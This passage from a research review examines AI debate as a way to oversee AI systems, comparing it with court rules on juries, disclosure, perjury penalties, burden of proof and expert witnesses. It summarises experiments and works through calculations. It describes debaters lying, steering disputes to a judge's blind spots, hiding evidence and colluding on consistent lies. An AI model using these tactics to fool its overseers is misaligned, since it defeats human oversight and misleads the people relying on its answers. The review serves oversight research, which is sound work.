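| Three judges, diverse | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the six-point gain in the diverse panels of seven was statistically significant on its own. The fall in the uniform panels of seven could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel almost certainly is not. Forcing a uniform panel of three to agree clearly lowered the accuracy of its decisions, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

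Judges in the uniform panels tended to join the majority. In panels of three, a judge who was alone in its answer after the debate changed it 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the lone judge switched to the majority's answer in 53.8% of cases. Minority judges told the true belief were more likely to abandon a correct answer (25.8%) than those told the false belief were to adopt one (17.7%). In the diverse panels of seven, minority judges were more likely to move towards the truth (27.8%) than away from it (11.1%).

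Carro and colleagues suggest that this could count against the idea that lies are harder to sustain than to refute. Their other, less worrying explanation is that the judges given the false belief may have followed their instructions more firmly. The instructions asked each judge to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been doing well at the role it was given.

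The benefit of diversity may also be limited to questions whose answers the models already know. Among panels of seven, the diverse ones were more accurate even before the debate, at 61.3% against 50.5%, because the false belief took hold less well in them. Discussion may then have helped their members return to facts that the models knew all along. The diverse panels also varied both the models and the invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

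The design has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. At least one belief they counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable. The questions were about single facts, which are easier to debate than a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also did not test voting in diverse panels, which may be the most useful combination.

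### Juries against judge hacking

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) proposes that a diverse jury could make judge hacking harder, because an argument that exploits one juror's weakness may not work on the rest. They expect a jury whose members share a bias to keep the resulting error, however many jurors it has.

A jury could protect against a debater who steers towards questions that a judge gets wrong. A single judge who is wrong on 2% of questions is very likely to be wrong on at least one of 100. With a jury, the debater has to find a question that most of the jurors get wrong.

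| Who decides | Chance that at least one of 100 questions works for the liar | Chance with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Three judges, independent errors | 11% | Nearly 100% |
| Seven judges, independent errors | 0.05% | 5% |
| Seven judges who share half of their errors | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Seven judges who err independently would be a strong defence, even against a debater who can choose from thousands of questions. But if half of each judge's errors are shared by all seven, most of that protection is lost, and adding more judges does not restore it. A large jury can reduce ε, the share of errors that Irving's protocol would tolerate, to the share of questions on which most of its members are wrong, but no further.

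A jury can make steering more effective. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the other fifth, where a common intuition misleads them. On a random question, one judge is right 60% of the time and a jury of seven about 71%, so the jury looks better in any ordinary test. But if a debater can steer every dispute to the questions where the intuition misleads, a single judge is right 20% of the time and the jury only 3%.

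The evidence on AI judges gives little reason to expect their errors to be independent. Three different language models together repeated nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes, and the best juries in *SLMJury* barely did better than a single judge. In Carro and colleagues' uniform panels, majority votes mostly reproduced the belief the researchers had given most of the judges. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any type of panel, even the diverse ones.

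Their results also suggest caution about weighting AI votes by confidence. AI judges told to hold a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so weighting would have favoured the errors. People are more promising jurors. Their confidence rose with their accuracy, and the vote of three did about as well as expected if their errors were independent. But the debaters they judged had never trained against them, and the researchers had fixed the debated statements in advance.

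The main gap in the evidence is that Carro and colleagues measured how often juries are right on average, whereas the argument for juries is about how they do on the worst questions a debater can find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this. A direct test would be to train some debaters against a single judge and others against a diverse jury, then check whether the jury takes longer to start rewarding false arguments. The jury might only delay the problem, because a debater that wins by persuading four of seven jurors can learn which arguments work on each of them and combine several in one speech.

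The comparison would also have to account for the total time judges spend. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list people's limited attention among the main obstacles to supervising AI. Seven people who each spend ten minutes on a debate use as much time as one person who spends seventy minutes, and that person might find the flaw by checking the argument properly.

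## Disclosure, penalties, burden of proof and neutral experts

Besides letting juries decide some cases, courts have rules about what each side must disclose, the penalties for lying, who wins when the evidence is unclear, and when a neutral expert should advise the judge or jury. Each of these rules has a counterpart in AI debate, and researchers have tried some of those counterparts.

### Disclosure

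A judge or jury can weigh only the evidence that somebody presents, and parties would rather hide evidence that hurts their case. American courts limit this in two main ways. In civil cases, discovery lets each side demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before the trial. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the defendant. But Michael and colleagues, comparing debate with litigation, cite critics who say that lawyers can still hide much of their evidence and win by surprising the other side. The effect of disclosure on verdicts is hard to measure, because evidence that a party successfully hides does not appear in the record.

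The effect of disclosure is easier to measure in AI debate, where the simplest form of disclosure is a program that checks quotations. Khan and colleagues used one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and also ran debates with only arguments and debates with only quotations. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotations alone. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with this judge. Checking did not fully protect AI judges, which sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

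A genuine quotation can still mislead. If a story says "Nobody believed that Hale had taken the money", a debater can quote "Hale had taken the money" and the program will verify it. A debater can also leave out the passage that matters. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right less often after consultancy than after debate, even though consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, against 3.5% for debaters). In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

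In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that passage, so equal access to the source serves much of the same purpose as the *Brady* rule in court. Access is no longer equal if only one debater has searched a large database or run an experiment. A developer would then need to make that debater hand over everything it found, including the results that hurt its case.

Evidence that the judge can check may keep debaters honest even when nobody uses it. Irving and colleagues informally tried a game in which two people saw a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could not see it. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the honest player says a certain point is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom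 of a small rectangle around the point. Revealing a pixel would settle a dispute about its colour, so a player who never reveals one has in effect accepted the other's claims about colour. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game.

Courts also make parties state their claims before the trial, which makes it harder to fit a story to the evidence as it comes out. A similar rule in the experiment with images of digits made the liar name a digit in advance. Accuracy was 88.9% with this rule and 74.4% when the liar could change its story during the game. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The rule may help less in debates in ordinary language, but it takes almost no effort to enforce.

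Debaters could also disclose how they reached their arguments. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The difficulty of refuting them is a serious limitation, because the opponent still has to convince a judge who cannot read the activations. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, the activations may not contain a lie to find.

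Written notes would be easier for a judge to read. Khan and colleagues let each debater plan in a scratchpad hidden from its opponent. Showing the scratchpads to the judge and the opponent would expose a debater that wrote that its answer was false. But an honest debater might list the weak points of its own case there, and its opponent could exaggerate them. American courts protect a lawyer's notes on a case partly because lawyers would otherwise stop writing things down. A debater that kept losing because of its notes could likewise learn in training to stop writing them.

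### Penalties for lying

Disclosure makes lies easier to catch, and penalties make them riskier to tell. Perjury, which means knowingly lying under oath about something important to the case, is a crime. A lawyer who deceives a court can lose the right to practise. But a witness can mislead a court without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a man whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company once had one. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for perjury, reasoning that the lawyer should have pressed him for a direct answer.

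The 2018 proposal for AI debate was stricter. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish any misleading behaviour that the opponent exposed, even if the verdict then left the original question unanswered. That rule could cover a true but evasive answer like Bronston's. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence posed a difficulty, since some of the evidence will probably be wrong. They proposed making debaters say how confident they were in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

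Losing the debate may not be enough of a penalty. Suppose a debater with the false answer is certain to lose if it argues honestly, but will win if it tells a lie that nobody catches. If a caught liar scores the same as any other loser, the lie is worth trying however likely the debater is to be caught. Now suppose a win scores 0.5, an ordinary loss −0.5, and a loss for lying −1. If the chance of being caught is *c*, the average score from lying is:

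0.5(1 − *c*) − *c* = 0.5 − 1.5*c*

This is better than −0.5 only if *c* is below two thirds, so the larger penalty deters any lie with a more than two-thirds chance of being caught. Similarly, Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores because a debater who is behind in a win-or-lose game has an incentive to gamble. But the scores are zero-sum, so if a caught liar loses 1 point, the opponent gains 1 instead of 0.5. This gives debaters a greater incentive to accuse honest opponents of lying.

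Michael and colleagues dropped the strict rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses, and told judges to decide which answer was right. They did this because honest debaters sometimes made mistakes, judges could not always tell whether someone had lied, and they wanted to see what customs would develop. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, but this sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In one case, the honest debater had misread the story. In another, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one was lying. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

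The value of the strict rule depends on how often honest debaters say something false. Suppose opponents expose a false statement by the dishonest debater in 40% of debates and by the honest one in 10%. When exactly one of them is caught, the strict rule gives the right verdict about 86% of the time. Without the rule, Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of all their debates. If honest debaters were caught in only 2% of debates, the rule would be right about 97% of the time. Michael and colleagues accordingly expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. But training could also make debaters better at making an honest mistake look like a lie, which would cancel some of that benefit.

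### Burden of proof

When neither side has proved its case, a court must usually still decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses. In most civil cases, the party making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, where a wrongful conviction is a worse error than a wrongful acquittal, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. The judge should accept it when accepting costs less:

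(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which means *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*)

The threshold is therefore *t* = *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the errors are equally bad, *t* is 0.5, as in most civil cases. If wrongly accepting the claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, *t* is 0.9.

In an AI debate, the burden of proof should fall on the debater whose answer would do more harm if people wrongly acted on it. Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to install, and installing an unsafe program does nine times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. The debater who says it is safe should have to make the judge at least 90% confident that it is. This reason for placing the burden, unlike the advantage in Shin's model of arbitration, still applies when both debaters are equally well informed.

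A high threshold helps the judge avoid approving unsafe programs, but makes it less accurate overall. If the judge correctly thinks a program is 80% likely to be safe, rejecting it will be the wrong answer four times in five. A high threshold is sensible when deciding whether to install the program, but it could do harm in training. If the debater who says "unsafe" wins whenever the judge is less than 90% sure the program is safe, that debater earns a full reward for many false accusations. A developer could avoid this by rewarding debaters according to the judge's stated probability and applying the threshold only when someone has to act on the answer.

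### When the judge should not decide

An AI judge can often return no verdict and pass the question to someone with more time, which a court usually can't do. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to wrongly rejecting a safe program, 9 to wrongly installing an unsafe one, and 0.5 to an expert review. For simplicity, assume the review is always right.

| Chance that the program is safe | Expected cost of installing | Expected cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
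|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Reject |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Review |
| 97% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.5 | Install |

The judge should ask for a review whenever the chance that the program is safe is between 50% and about 94%. If a review cost more than 0.9, it would never be worthwhile, and the judge should apply the 90% threshold.

These calculations work only if a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A developer who relied on their stated confidence would accept answers that should have failed a 90% threshold. AI judges can be even less well calibrated. When Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict but remained more than 98% confident. Developers should therefore base thresholds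 on a judge's measured accuracy at each level of confidence, which they would have to keep measuring as the debaters learn.

Declining to decide also loses some correct verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. Since overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the discarded verdicts must have been right.

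The debaters themselves could say that a question cannot be settled, and Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice might claim that a game of Go will last too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. She then plays to delay the end, while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim. Otherwise she has shown that the debate was too short to settle the question. A developer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice if they failed to plead it on a question where they should have.

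Michael and colleagues describe a more cautious option, in which the judge decides only when one side has provided positive proof. This gives up some of the power of the original design, where an opponent's failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it. If a debate without a verdict counts as a draw, a debater with a false answer also has a reason to confuse the judge, as it would if unsure verdicts were discarded. If the side with the burden of proof lost every unclear debate instead, it would have no reason to cause confusion, but its opponent would have a stronger one.

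### Experts who take sides

A judge who cannot settle a technical dispute might ask an expert, but experts tend to favour whoever hires them. This may be because lawyers choose experts who already favour their side, or because experts come to favour that side after being hired. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most research on the problem has been field studies, which cannot tell such explanations apart.

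In an experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and deceived them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on two standard tests of reoffending risk. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, enough to put the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores if the scores followed a bell curve. The experts were experienced, and they knew the tests from a two-day workshop they attended in exchange for the work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

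The bias seems to grow when experts have more room for judgement. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that it was stronger on Murrie and colleagues' less standardised test, a checklist for psychopathic traits. A study of 100 experts on how easily questioning can influence child witnesses also suggests this, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

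Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment found a form of bias that a court could easily miss. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. All three groups rated the allegation about equally credible, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim's side. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several explanations in a table, but this made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than the researchers first planned, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

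### Experts appointed by the court

A court-appointed expert does not work for either side. Federal trial judges in the United States can appoint one but rarely do. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) surveyed these judges and received 431 replies. Only 20% had ever appointed an expert, although 87% of those who answered the question thought this could help in some cases. They generally preferred to leave evidence to the parties. They also often realised too late that they needed help, or had trouble arranging payment.

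When courts did appoint experts, they nearly always followed the experts' advice. Of 58 trial judges who described how a case ended, 51 said the outcome matched the expert's view and two said it did not. In one set of cases, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who said their working conditions had injured them. The juries followed the doctor's findings for every worker, which sometimes favored the worker and sometimes the employer.

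This does not establish that the experts were right, or that courts trusted them blindly. Trial judges tended to appoint experts when the parties' own evidence had not settled the issue, so they often had little else to rely on. Twenty-one of the 51 volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the main one.

Mock-jury experiments on neutral experts have had mixed results. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a video of a rape trial and found that they gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than the parties' experts. But jurors who deliberated responded less to what the court-appointed expert said. If a neutral title makes people pay less attention to an expert's testimony, they may be less likely to notice its mistakes.

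By contrast, Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found that jurors in a car accident case sided with the court's expert in every condition except the one where the expert favoured a company over an injured individual. This expert may have had more influence because each side also had its own expert, so the court's expert could break a tie. Neither experiment tested whether a neutral expert made verdicts more accurate.

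In AI debate, the neutral expert could be another model that advises the judge without arguing for either answer. Michael and colleagues object that a neutral AI investigator would need a reason to tell the truth, and that debate is used precisely because there is no direct way to reward truth. The objection is weaker for questions that people can check, because a developer could measure the model's accuracy on them. On harder questions, a judge who nearly always follows the neutral model is in effect letting it decide.

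### Experts who work together

Some courts let each side hire its own expert but change how the experts give evidence. The two experts meet, write a joint report and testify together, and each can question the other. Lawyers call this concurrent testimony, or "hot tubbing". Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence* that some courts in Australia and Canada adopted it because they worried about partisan experts. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016), it is common in Australia, though not in jury trials, and nobody had yet studied its use in the United States.

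The best available test, *Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021), followed experts from the time they joined a case until they testified. Those who favoured one side at the start remained biased whether they testified jointly or in the traditional way, and their bias did not weaken as the case went on. A joint session might still help a trial judge see where the experts disagree.

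AI models change their answers more readily. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to find the truth together instead of defending opposite answers. In each round, the models identified the crux of their disagreement, then each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

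The 620 questions covered science and other subjects and were hard. On each one, two stronger models had disagreed and one had been right. The table gives average accuracy across three sets of questions and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| A separate argument from each model | 59.3% | 54.6% |
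| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| A collaborative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Judges did 12.9 percentage points better on average with collaboration than with debate. But with GPT-4o and Claude, they did even better when each model argued separately. The better model in each pair was right about 65% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model to trust could have done about as well by ignoring the discussion.

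Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge's ability, using GPT-4o and Claude. Compared with debate, collaboration raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. This is probably because the judge had little influence in collaboration. The models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A judge who always accepts the models' answer is right only as often as they are. If they are right 60% of the time, debate would be more accurate than collaboration for a judge who can pick the right side in 70% of debates, but less accurate for one who can only guess.

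### When both models agree on an error

Every discussion began with one model giving the right answer, yet many ended with both giving the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Their figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that this happened on more than a third of the questions. The models usually said they were highly confident even when they were keeping or adopting a wrong answer, so their stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. GPT-4o changed its answers particularly often, switching from a wrong answer to the right one in 50% of its recorded decisions and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%.

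These models were trying to be helpful, and nobody trained them on the results of their discussions. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models would generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledged that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. Training could make agreement traps more common. If both models earn a reward whenever the judge accepts their shared answer, neither gains by exposing an error that the judge would miss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected it because the two could collude by telling consistent lies.

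A developer could use collaboration to find the crux and then return to debate. Once the models agree, a fresh copy could try to refute their answer before the judge accepts it. Similarly, American federal courts let both sides cross-examine a court-appointed expert. The fresh copy might share the same mistake, or it might learn to attack every answer, as the critics in the mathematics experiments did. But the judge would still have a chance to hear an objection that the collaborating models had dropped. Researchers could test this method on Jiang and colleagues' agreement traps and on discussions that ended in the right answer, to see whether judges get better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only become more sceptical of both.
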